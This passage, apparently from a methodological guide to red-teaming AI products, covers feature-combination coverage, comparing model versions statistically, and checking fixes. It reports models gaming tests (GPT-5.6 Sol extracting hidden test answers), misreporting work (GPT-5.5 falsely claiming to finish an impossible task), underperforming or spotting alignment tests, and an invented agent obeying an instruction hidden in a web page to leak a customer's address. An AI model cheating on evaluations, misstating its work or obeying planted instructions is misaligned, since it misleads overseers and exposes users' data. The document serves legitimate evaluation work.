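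The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, used early access to the agent to learn how the system was built, and later red-teamed the released product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two software flaws that could, in certain circumstances, have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session. The attacker could also have impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

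CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because the product's other protections would block an attack. After further analysis, the team combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack got past the protections about half the time. A software security team working alone might well have judged the flaws harmless, and an AI red team might never have looked for them. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

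The repair time is impressively short, but the released product was exposed until CAISI reported the attack. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), the US government's announcement, confirms the collaboration but refers readers to the companies for details, so the success rate and repair time come from OpenAI.

AISI had a different task and much deeper access. From May 2025, it tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it safeguard prototypes, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off individual protections so AISI could test the remaining ones separately, and built custom configurations in response to AISI's findings. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed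 vulnerability reports.

Testing one safeguard at a time is efficient, but it can't reveal a gap between two of them. OpenAI writes that testing the whole product from end to end was especially useful. AISI found configuration faults that let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. Even a perfect classifier would not have caught this material, because it never reached the classifier. However, AISI worked with account bans disabled and could see things a real attacker could not, so some of its successes would be much harder for an outsider to repeat. AISI judged that the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end.

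A developer can also handle a dangerous combination by leaving out one of its features. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI disabled memory entirely when it launched the agent, because red teamers had shown how an attacker might use it to leak data bit by bit. This makes the agent somewhat less convenient for users, but leaves testers fewer combinations to check. The launch results therefore don't show how the agent behaves with memory on.

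### Release to a few customers, then to everyone

Developers can stage a release by audience as well as by feature. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on June 26, 2026, and began the general release on July 9. Quartz (2026) reports that the Trump administration had asked for a staggered release while federal agencies evaluated the model. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reports that 20 partners had access through Amazon's Bedrock service.

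The preview gave partners access to the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but not ChatGPT. OpenAI explains in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it wanted to learn whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. Vetted partners are well placed to report a filter that blocks honest work. But they are a poor sample of the people who would attack the product, so seeing little misuse during the preview would be weak evidence that the safeguards constrain it.

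OpenAI published a system card for each stage, which makes it possible to compare them.

| | Preview, June 26 | General release, July 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Small group of trusted partners | The public |
| Interfaces | API and Codex | ChatGPT, Codex and API |
| OpenAI's judgement of the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview period | Sufficient for general availability |
| Share of harmful cybersecurity cases that the monitor caught | 81.6% | 80.6% |
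| Share of harmful biology cases that the monitor caught | 94.8% | 94.8% |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) supports a narrower claim than the July card, although both describe models with the same names. The two cards give identical scores for how well the models themselves refuse biology requests. This could mean that the weights stayed the same and only the systems around the models changed, or OpenAI may have reprinted the preview results in July. The small drop in the cybersecurity score could come from a change in the filter or in the test.

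In July, OpenAI also stressed that it was taking a more conservative approach to cybersecurity. It said GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Users who were blocked in ChatGPT or Codex could retry their prompt on a less capable model. Because OpenAI compared the safeguards with those of previous models, not with the preview's, a partner who had tested in June could not tell from this figure whether the filters had become stricter since then.

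The July card contains far more about outside testing. Four private red-teaming organisations received access on June 3, more than three weeks before the preview, and worked for over a month. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many forbidden requests with little adjustment. They used a special API endpoint that copied the product's behaviour, which is a good way to test filters but might not reveal a fault in the ChatGPT app. OpenAI says it mitigated all of their findings before launch.

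AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the ones it received, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar attacks. OpenAI went ahead with the general release and said that testing by AISI, other outsiders and its own automated tools would continue. The case for waiting was that testers kept finding new attacks quickly. OpenAI's case for going ahead was that broad access helps defenders find and fix flaws, and that no safeguard has to stop an attacker alone. The cards don't settle which case was stronger, but they show that the model reached general release while testers were still finding problems.

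The safeguards in GPT-5.6 differed between models. Sol and Terra had classifiers that monitored their internal activations while they generated text, and Luna did not. An attack that succeeded on Luna could have failed on Sol for that reason alone.

### Different systems on the same day

Developers often switch on a new version for some accounts before others, so that a fault affects fewer people and engineers can stop the rollout. When GPT-5.6 was released to the public, Android Authority reported that it might take 24 hours to reach everyone. During that time, two testers using ChatGPT could have been using different models.

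Access also depends on a user's plan and region, and these differences last longer. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's Chat tab to GPT-6 and introducing a feature that builds interactive elements, such as calculators, into answers. Paying customers were to get GPT-6 Sol starting that day, and people on the Free and Go plans were to get GPT-6 Luna starting the next day. The Pro reasoning option stayed on GPT-6 Astra and did not support the new feature. OpenAI notes that later that month, some Plus and Pro users might see GPT-6.1 Terra among their default settings where others saw GPT-6.1 Sol. When OpenAI launched "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, it excluded Pro users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

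Suppose a developer has switched on a faulty feature for a random 20% of accounts. If five testers have one account each, there is a 33% chance (0.8^5) that none of them has the feature. In that case, they cannot find the fault however many prompts they send, because the feature is switched on by account. With 20 accounts, the chance that none has the feature falls to about 1%.

Outside testers can reduce the problem by noting the plan, region, app version and visible features of each account they use. Tests before launch work better if the developer supplies accounts with the relevant features fixed on or off. Ordinary accounts are still useful after launch because they show what customers receive.

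### Choosing which combinations to test

A product with five features that can each be on or off has 32 configurations. Testing each one for a working day would take more than six weeks, about three times as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1.

Pairwise coverage, a common shortcut from software testing, uses a smaller set of configurations in which every pair of features appears in all four possible settings: both off, both on, and each on without the other. Five features form 10 pairs and therefore 40 pair settings, which six configurations can cover.

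| Run | Browser | Private files | Terminal | Memory | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On | On | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off | On | On |
| 5 | On | On | On | Off | On |
| 6 | On | On | On | On | Off |

The browser and private files, the dangerous pair from the earlier example, are both off in run 1. Only files are on in run 2, only the browser is on in run 3, and both are on in the other three runs. Every other pair follows the same pattern.

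The shortcut leaves 26 of the 32 configurations untested. In this set, the untested ones include the configuration with all five features on, which may well be what a paying customer gets. The six runs also cover only 50 of the 80 possible settings of three features (10 groups of three, with 8 settings each). Each of the missing 30 has one feature on and the other two off.

Fewer features usually means less risk, unless the missing features are protections. The last two columns could be protections, such as an output filter and a rule that the user must confirm each action. In that case, a leak that occurs only when the browser is on and both protections are off would never appear in these six runs.

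A different set of six runs can also reach 100% pairwise coverage but miss different combinations. One such set keeps run 1 and switches on only three neighbouring features in each of the other five runs, counting the first column as the neighbour of the last. Every pair setting still appears, but only 5 of the 10 possible groups of three features are ever all on in the same run, compared with all 10 in the table above. A tester who worries about features accumulating should therefore prefer the table.

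Testers can also cover a setting without finding its faults. A tester would need five independent attempts to cut the chance of missing an attack like CAISI's to about 3%. Order matters too, and a table of switches does not record it. With memory on, an attacker could plant something in one session that has an effect only in a later one, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends multi-step tests that trace how an attack spreads. Tracking coverage can help testers choose which product to open, but they still have to devise the attack, as CAISI did when it combined two apparently useless flaws with a hijacked agent.

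For these reasons, a team with 10 days should not spend them all filling in a table of configurations. It could run the six configurations in six days and choose what to test in the other four days by risk. The version that most people will receive at launch should come first, which here is probably the one with every feature on.

The next priority is any combination of features that includes text from strangers, access to private information and a way to send that information out. If the table already includes such a combination, it may deserve a second day of more inventive attacks. A day of testing with the protections switched off would show how much the product depends on them. The team could use the last day to investigate anything that looked odd earlier in the week.

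Some combinations will be impossible. For example, the Pro option in ChatGPT did not support interactive answers. The team should drop these combinations and then check the coverage again. Without run 2, for example, nobody would have tested private files with the browser off.

OpenAI concedes that "no evaluation can represent every product configuration", and keeps a rapid-response process for jailbreaks found later. Relying on later fixes is reasonable for faults a developer can repair in a day, but much less so for a leak of private files, which a repair cannot undo. Feature combinations that could cause irreversible harm are worth testing before launch, even when they seem unlikely.

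## Telling a change in the model from a change in the testing

When testers receive a new version partway through the testing window, comparing the share of attacks that succeeded before and after the update doesn't by itself show whether the new version is safer. By the time they test it, they have had more practice, written new prompts and perhaps changed how they score results. Any of these can change the success rate as much as new weights can.

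| Possible cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Further training changes what the model refuses | Run the same prompts on both versions and keep everything else constant |
| Testers' skill | By week three, the testers know which approaches work | Let the same people attack both versions in the same weeks |
| Prompts | The team replaces crude requests with subtle ones | Run each week's prompts on both versions |
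| Safeguards | The developer switches on a filter between tests | Match the filters, or test both versions with and without them |
| Scoring | A new grader counts partial answers as successes | Re-score all stored answers with one grader |
| Number of attempts | The team tries each request ten times instead of once | Compare success per attempt |
| Chance | The same model answers differently the next day | Run one version twice |

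A record of each configuration will show which of these things changed, but not how much each one mattered.

### A safer model with a higher success rate

Suppose a team's attacks on version A succeed 20% of the time in week one. The developer then supplies version B, and the team's attacks on B succeed 30% of the time in week three. The update seems to have made the model more vulnerable. To check, the team runs its week-one prompts on B and its week-three prompts on A.

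| Prompts | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Week one | 20% | 10% |
| Week three | 45% | 30% |

B resists both sets of prompts better than A does. The raw rate rose because the team's prompts improved by more than the model did.

How much the model and the prompts each contributed to the 10-point rise depends on which change the team counts first. Changing the model first lowers the rate from 20% to 10%, and changing the prompts then raises it to 30%, so the model contributes −10 points and the prompts +20. Changing the prompts first raises the rate from 20% to 45%, and changing the model then lowers it to 30%, so the model contributes −15 points and the prompts +25. Neither order is more correct, so the team should publish all four rates.

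The week-three prompts are the better evidence that B is safer. The team wrote them while attacking B, so they should suit B's weaknesses more than A's, yet they still work better on A. The week-one prompts may work poorly on B partly because the team had fitted them to A.

The raw 30% is still useful because it better indicates how B would fare against practised attackers. The 45% shows that the team badly underestimated A's weaknesses in week one.

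### Running both versions side by side

The team could fill in the table only because it still had A in week three. If the developer had withdrawn A when it supplied B, nobody would have known about the 45%. Access to the old and new versions at the same time is therefore one of the most useful things a developer can offer its testers, and providing it for a few weeks probably costs little.

Two versions of a model are sometimes available at the same time. In August 2026, ChatGPT's Plus and Pro users received an updated GPT-5.6 Sol while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). An outsider could have attacked both versions in the same week, but they were in different products, so a difference in results might have come from the product rather than the model.

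A team also needs a fixed set of prompts that includes the ones that failed. Suppose each of 100 prompts has a 30% chance of succeeding on model A. About 30 succeed, and the team saves only those. If it runs those 30 on the same model again, about 9 will succeed. The success rate appears to fall from 100% to 30% even though the model hasn't changed, because the team kept only the prompts that happened to succeed the first time.

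Conversations are harder to replay, because an attacker's second message depends on the first answer. One solution is to keep the conversation and regenerate only the last reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the company did this before release, using real conversations between users and GPT-5.4 Thinking with identifying details removed. GPT-5.5 wrote a new final reply to each, and software labelled the results.

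OpenAI also replayed the conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model that had originally answered them. The rates of bad behaviour differed from those in the original traffic, so the replay method had introduced a bias. Anyone who compared GPT-5.5's replayed answers with GPT-5.4's original ones would have mistaken some of that bias for a change in the model. Comparing the two models' replayed answers is fairer but still imperfect, because GPT-5.5 had to continue conversations in which GPT-5.4 had written all the earlier replies.

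The alternative is to let an attacker adapt to each version, with the same time and number of attempts for each. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, including a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage AI safety research, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to improvise the user's messages and the results of tool calls. They based some scenarios on how Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier Opus 4.5 checkpoint had behaved, which is a sensible way to find strange behaviour but may make those two models look stranger than the others.

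For one comparison, the team used the final Opus 4.5 because the preview was no longer accessible. It disclosed the substitution and argued that the result was probably representative, since the two versions had scored very similarly on related measures.

The order of testing also matters, because a tester who always attacks A before B brings more practice to B. Half of the testers should therefore start with B. Automated prompts should go to the two versions in random order, so that an afternoon of server trouble affects both about equally.

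Graders should not know which version wrote an answer, since someone who expects the update to help may favor B in close cases. Removing names and dates is easy, but style can still reveal the version. If B refuses in one line and A refused in paragraphs, the graders will soon work out which is which.

When several parts of a product have changed at once, testers can undo the changes one at a time. Anthropic did this in April 2026 by removing individual lines from Claude Code's system prompt. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that weeks of testing before launch had found no decline, and that a 3% drop caused by one line appeared only when engineers ran a broader set of evaluations. A separate bug, which made Claude forget its earlier reasoning, took over a week to trace, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. At first, Anthropic found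 it hard to distinguish users' complaints from normal variation in feedback.

### A paired comparison of 100 prompts

Suppose the team runs the same 100 prompts once on each version. Thirty succeed on A, 18 succeed on B, and 14 succeed on both.

| | Succeeds on B | Fails on B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on A | 14 | 16 |
| Fails on A | 4 | 66 |

Eighty prompts had the same outcome on both versions, so they say nothing about which is safer. The evidence is in the other 20, of which 16 succeeded only on A and 4 only on B. If the versions were equally vulnerable, each of these 20 would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 20 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 4, in either direction:

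p = 2 × (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2^20 ≈ 0.012

The numbers in the brackets count the ways to get zero, one, two, three or four heads. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 1.2% of the time, which is fairly strong evidence that B is safer on prompts like these. If the team had treated the results as two unrelated sets of 100, Fisher's exact test would have given a p-value of about 0.07. Pairing helps because it removes the effect of differences in difficulty between prompts.

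B's estimated improvement is 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 20, so the true improvement could be quite small. The p-value doesn't measure how much safer B is. The team should also read the four transcripts in which only B failed. Those failures may be bad luck or the first sign of a new weakness.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If the team wrote 20 requests in five wordings each, it has much less evidence than 100 independent prompts would give. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) treats each underlying question as one unit, however many paraphrases it has.

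Testers also need to limit how many comparisons they make. If a team divides its results into 20 independent categories and nothing has changed, there is up to a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level.

Kaplan recommends starting with a null test, which compares a model with itself. The average difference should be zero, and the spread around zero shows how much apparent change is only noise. In his experiments on two small open models, most of the noise came from the models' own variability rather than from the AI that graded them, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have. Teams short of time could therefore add questions before improving the grader, although the balance may differ for tests that are harder to grade.

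The versions may still differ when a result is not statistically significant. If only five prompts have different outcomes, even a 5–0 split gives a p-value of 0.0625. Kaplan's method therefore also includes reporting how large a change could have gone undetected. The tester can compare this with an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference agreed in advance to be too small to matter.

### No failures in 200 trials

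Teams often run out of time on the last version and add its results to those from earlier ones. Suppose a team runs 200 trials over several weeks and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 200 trials, the bound is about 1.5%. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.) The team might report that it is 95% confident the failure rate is below 1.5%.

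But if the team ran only 20 of those trials on the last version, the bound for that version is about 14%. The other 180 trials tested versions that nobody will use. If the last update had raised the failure rate from zero to 10%, the team would still have a 12% chance of seeing no failures in its 20 trials. The team would need 59 trials of the last version without a failure to lower the bound to 5%, and 199 to lower it to 1.5%.

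Pooling can also hide an improvement. If A failed in 18 of 180 trials and B in none of 20, the pooled failure rate is 9%, which describes neither version. But the team still can't claim that B is better than A, because a version with A's 10% failure rate would pass all 20 trials about one time in eight.

Pooling results across versions is reasonable when the team has good reason to think the failure rate stayed the same, for example because the developer changed only the colour of a button. The team should then report the result for each version first, followed by the pooled figure and the assumption behind it.

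The 1.5% bound applies only to requests like the ones the team sent, and real attackers will look for requests that work better. It also holds only if the grader noticed every failure. If the grader misses one failure in five, the bound rises to about 1.9%.

### Changes in scoring

METR measures software tasks by how long they take people. Its estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete shows how much scoring alone can affect a result. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some runs, it extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR calculated the estimate in three ways.

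| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers were the same. Discarding the runs is not a neutral compromise, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

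A comparison with an earlier model must at least score cheating by the same rule for both, but that may not be enough. If one version cheats often and the other rarely, counting cheating as failure lowers the first version's score much more, and part of the difference will reflect honesty rather than ability. METR adds that the harness prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so a small edit to the instructions could also change the score.

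Counting several attempts as one trial causes a similar problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% method was counted as successful if the most promising of 392 responses succeeded, while the other method had a single response. With 392 tries, an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases. An attack with a 5% chance per attempt succeeds at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time. A team that goes from one attempt per trial in week one to ten in week three could therefore report an eightfold rise in success rate on an unchanged model.

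Graders also make mistakes, and these may differ between versions. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems truly succeed 50% of the time and an automated grader is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The grader is stricter with the first system. The figures imply that it catches 76% of the real successes there and wrongly flags 16% of the safe answers, while on the second system it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%.

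Kaplan points out that a grader's biases cancel out when it rates a model before and after a change, as long as those biases stay the same. They may not if the update makes answers longer or more hedged. A team can check by having people re-grade a random sample of answers from each version and calculating the grader's error rates separately for each.

Real graders do make such mistakes. On OpenAI's benchmark for hateful content, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 where GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 0.943, an apparent decline in safety. OpenAI investigated and attributed the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Souly and colleagues used an AI grader to look for sabotage, and when people reviewed some of the transcripts it had flagged, they found that all of those flags were false.

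Such reviews are valuable, but testers should apply them to both versions. If they re-read only the results that make the new model look bad, they will correct only the errors that count against it and leave the old model's score as it was.

### Mismatched safeguards

SecureBio found a mismatch of safeguards when it tested GPT-5.5. It had access to two pre-release checkpoints from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the API's filters for biological content switched off. One of its benchmarks has 542 prompts, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. The later checkpoint handled the harmless prompts about as well as GPT-5.4 did, but refused fewer of the harmful ones.

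GPT-5.4's refusal rate included requests that its filters had blocked, whereas GPT-5.5 was tested without filters, so the apparent step backwards for safety may be due to the change in testing. SecureBio rightly concluded that it could not say how accurately GPT-5.5 would refuse requests in deployment. It was in the same position as a team that knew only the 20% and the 30% in the earlier example. Testing both models without filters would have isolated their trained refusals, and testing both with filters would have shown what users would experience.

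The mismatch also affected SecureBio's human testers. Three experts spent about 22 hours talking with the checkpoints and found them hard to compare directly with GPT-5.4 because the guardrails differed.

Refusals can distort comparisons of ability too. On a test about dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions but scored higher than the new GPT-5.5 checkpoint on those it answered. If the questions it refused were the harder ones, this comparison overstates its relative ability. Comparing the two models only on questions that both answered would be fairer. A refusal also doesn't always mean that the model withheld the answer. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint sometimes declined a task and then supplied much of the solution as an "alternative", so a grader that looked only for refusals would have overstated its safety.

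### Models that recognise tests

A model's test results may also improve because it has become better at spotting tests, in which case users may see no benefit. When Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for deception and sabotage, the model voiced at least moderate suspicion in 22.1% of samples that it was in an alignment test, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3-Codex. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes the GPT-5.5 checkpoint as a representative final one and the GPT-5.4 checkpoint as near-final, so those two were close to release but not necessarily the versions users received.

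GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not deliberately underperform on any of a group of Apollo's tasks designed to tempt it to, but this result is hard to interpret. On one related test, it voiced suspicion in 52% of the samples that gave it a reason to underperform, and in none of the others. The model may have lost the inclination to underperform, or it may have recognised the temptation as a test. It also did worse than GPT-5.4 on an impossible programming task, which it falsely claimed to have completed in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

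The next model appeared to reverse the trend. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. That 43% is nearly double the 22.1% that OpenAI published for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint in April. The checkpoint, the tasks or the threshold for counting a remark may have differed. The drop to 16% is nearly two-thirds if measured from the 43%, but about a quarter if measured from April's figure.

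A lower rate of mentioning tests is not necessarily good news. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol may be worse at recognising tests, but that OpenAI's system card warns of more worrying explanations. A model could notice a test without mentioning it. Souly and colleagues found some support for separating noticing from mentioning. Without reasoning, the Opus 4.5 preview brought up the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. When asked directly to tell tests from real use, the preview did slightly better than Sonnet 4.5.

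### Did ChatGPT get worse?

The best-known dispute about a changing model began with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly also fell, from 21% to 5%.

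Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed. In a version of the null test, running the same snapshot twice gave different answers 2.8% of the time for March and 7.0% for June. Chance could therefore explain only a small part of the change.

Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology) that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. An update usually involves only further post-training, which can change how a model responds to a particular prompt without reducing its capability.

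GPT-4's code-writing results got worse or better between March and June depending on how one scores the same answers. The share of its programs that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share that passed rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

In the first version of the study, the prime-number test used 500 numbers, all of them prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June one nearly always answered "composite". On their account, both versions were guessing, and the March version scored higher because its usual guess was correct for every number in the original test.

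Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the fall from 84.0% to 51.1% comes from this balanced set. A model that always answered "prime" would score 50% on it, so the March version did better than that. But Narayanan and Kapoor's composites were harder, because they had excluded numbers with a factor below 30. About 95% of composites in the range have such a factor. The March version could have caught the easy composites and guessed on the hard ones, in which case both teams' results are correct.

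Much of the fall came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to an instruction to reason step by step. In March it followed the instruction, with responses averaging 638 characters, but in June it usually just gave an answer, averaging about 4 characters. Without the instruction, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later listed this kind of problem among the hard ones in evaluation, because a tester may be measuring something intrinsic to the model or only an artefact of the prompt. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were improving or declining.

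Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the study did not show a loss of ability, but changed behaviour often matters just as much to a red team. A refusal is a behaviour, and a company whose software stops working still has a problem even if a different prompt would fix it. The distinction between ability and behaviour also applies to improvements. When GPT-4 began to refuse sensitive questions more often, it presumably could still have answered them.

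### Newer studies of drift

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) defines behavioural drift as unintended changes in a hosted model that can violate the assumptions built into an application. Newer studies have found large examples of drift, and some of these studies have better controls than the ChatGPT study.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another AI model played the user for 20 turns. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, as good behaviour, such as pushing back. In October, with the same 14 opening prompts and API name, the proportions had roughly reversed.

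The October team compared its results with an earlier benchmark run, so the testing itself could have changed between the two. But ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both months, and its scores would probably have moved if the simulated user or the grader had changed much. An unchanged older model can therefore serve as a control, and testers should include one whenever they can.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared the API with the ChatGPT website. ChatGPT-4o behaved badly nearly twice as much through the API, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website. A team that switched from one to the other between weeks could have seen behavior improve or worsen even if the model had not changed.

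Their findings are a good reason to date every result and repeat important tests, but not to give up testing. Their conclusion that safety testing is "practically for naught" if the deployed model can differ the next day goes too far, because they tested ChatGPT-5 under an undated name, not a fixed snapshot, and their ChatGPT-4o results held up for two months.

It would help to know whether a model had changed before arguing about why its scores moved. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues describe a cheap way to check. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a short prompt to 189 API endpoints and recorded the probabilities each model gave to the most likely first tokens of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the method compares the averages of two batches of responses. It then shuffles the responses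 between the batches many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

At six of the ten providers, with 147 endpoints between them, they found 36 likely changes. Monitoring one endpoint for a year with the single letter "x" as the prompt would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices. The method works only where an API reveals the probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on the OpenRouter service did. It also can't show whether a change came from a new safety policy or new hardware. But a tester who sees a jump between week one and week three would know to look for a change on the developer's side.

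A change in a model sometimes barely affects its answers. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share rose. A tester who used only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have reported no change for most of that range.

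Kaplan induced the drift on purpose, in a small model, so the effect may be weaker in a large commercial model after an ordinary update. But developers do change how much their products reason, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in March 2026. Testers therefore learn more from comparing two versions if they run each with reasoning on and off, or at high and low effort if reasoning can't be switched off.

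## Checking that a reported problem has been fixed

Developers often change a model during testing because a tester has reported a problem. When they then announce a fix, they could be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The reported example no longer works | Repeated attempts with the same attack on the old and new versions, in the same configuration |
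| The fix covers the whole class of similar attacks | Variants that the developer has not seen, and new attacks by people who know about the fix |
| Nothing else got worse | The earlier tests again on both versions, including harmless requests that the model should answer |
| The release version contains the fix | A test of the configuration that users receive |

Model K, the invented assistant from the sample record, obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page and emailed a customer's address to a stranger. Suppose the developer says it has fixed this. The page the tester used may now be harmless, while the same instruction still works in an email attachment. The new version might also refuse to summarise any page that contains instructions, even a recipe. If the fix is a filter that runs only on the evaluator's account, it will not protect customers.

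Outside testers usually need the developer's help to confirm that the release version contains a fix. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for example, gives results for "the representative launch candidate", and an outsider has to trust the developer about which version that is. Testers can also replay the attack on the public product after launch, which takes little effort. But if a filter blocks the attack, they still won't know whether the developer fixed the underlying model.

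### Why one failed replay proves little

Suppose an attack works 40% of the time. A tester who replays it once on the new version has a 60% chance of seeing it fail even if the developer has fixed nothing. Without a fix, six failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time (0.6^6), so six replays is a reasonable minimum for this attack. Attacks that work less often need many more replays.

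| Success rate on the old version | Chance that one replay fails with no fix | Failures in a row needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 6 |
| 15% (Model K's leak) | 85% | 19 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |

Six failed replays help rule out a fix that does nothing, but they don't rule out a weak one. If the developer had halved the 40% success rate to 20%, all six replays would still fail about a quarter of the time.

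A developer who tries many patches can also mistake a useless one for a fix. If it tries ten useless patches and replays the attack six times against each, there is a 38% chance that at least one will seem to work. The developer should therefore run a second set of replays against any patch that passes before calling it a fix.

The tester often doesn't know how reliably the attack worked originally, because testers save only the attacks that happened to succeed. Suppose a team tries 200 attacks once each, of which 180 are weak and work 5% of the time, while 20 are strong and work 60% of the time. The team can expect to save 21 findings, 9 from weak attacks and 12 from strong ones. If it replays all 21 once on the unchanged model, only about 8 will work, and the developer could mistake the other 13 for fixes.

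To avoid this, the team should replay the saved attacks on the old version as well as the new one, and not count the original success. Here are four possible results for one attack, with 20 replays on each version.

| Successes on the old version | Successes on the new version | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | Strong evidence of a fix (p ≈ 0.003, Fisher's exact test) |
| 8 | 3 | Perhaps a partial fix, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about 16% of the time |
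| 1 | 0 | Almost no evidence either way |
| 0 | 0 | The original success was a fluke, or the replay differs from the original test |

The new version scored zero in three of the four rows, but only one of those is good evidence of a fix.

If an attack fails every time on both versions, the tester should check whether their account has been flagged. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. A red teamer who has spent weeks sending attacks could easily look like such a user. The attack might then fail from that account but work from a new one.

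An attack can also fail because it confuses the model so badly that its answers are useless. OpenAI ruled this out when it measured a fix to GPT-5.6 Sol. With safeguards running, the model solved 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, under the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated red teaming had found. After further mitigations, it solved none. With blocking switched off, it solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely affected the model's abilities. The drop to 0% is therefore good evidence that the safeguards now stop that attack. OpenAI rightly limits its claim to that attack, since AISI kept finding other universal jailbreaks for the same model.

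### Fixes that fit only the reported prompts

A developer can stop the reported prompts from working without repairing the weakness behind them. For example, a filter trained on 20 prompts that share a phrase may learn only to block that phrase, which attackers will then leave out.

Testers can detect a narrow fix like this with held-out variants. They write a set of prompts that exploit the same weakness, report a random selection (for example, 20 out of 60) and withhold the rest.

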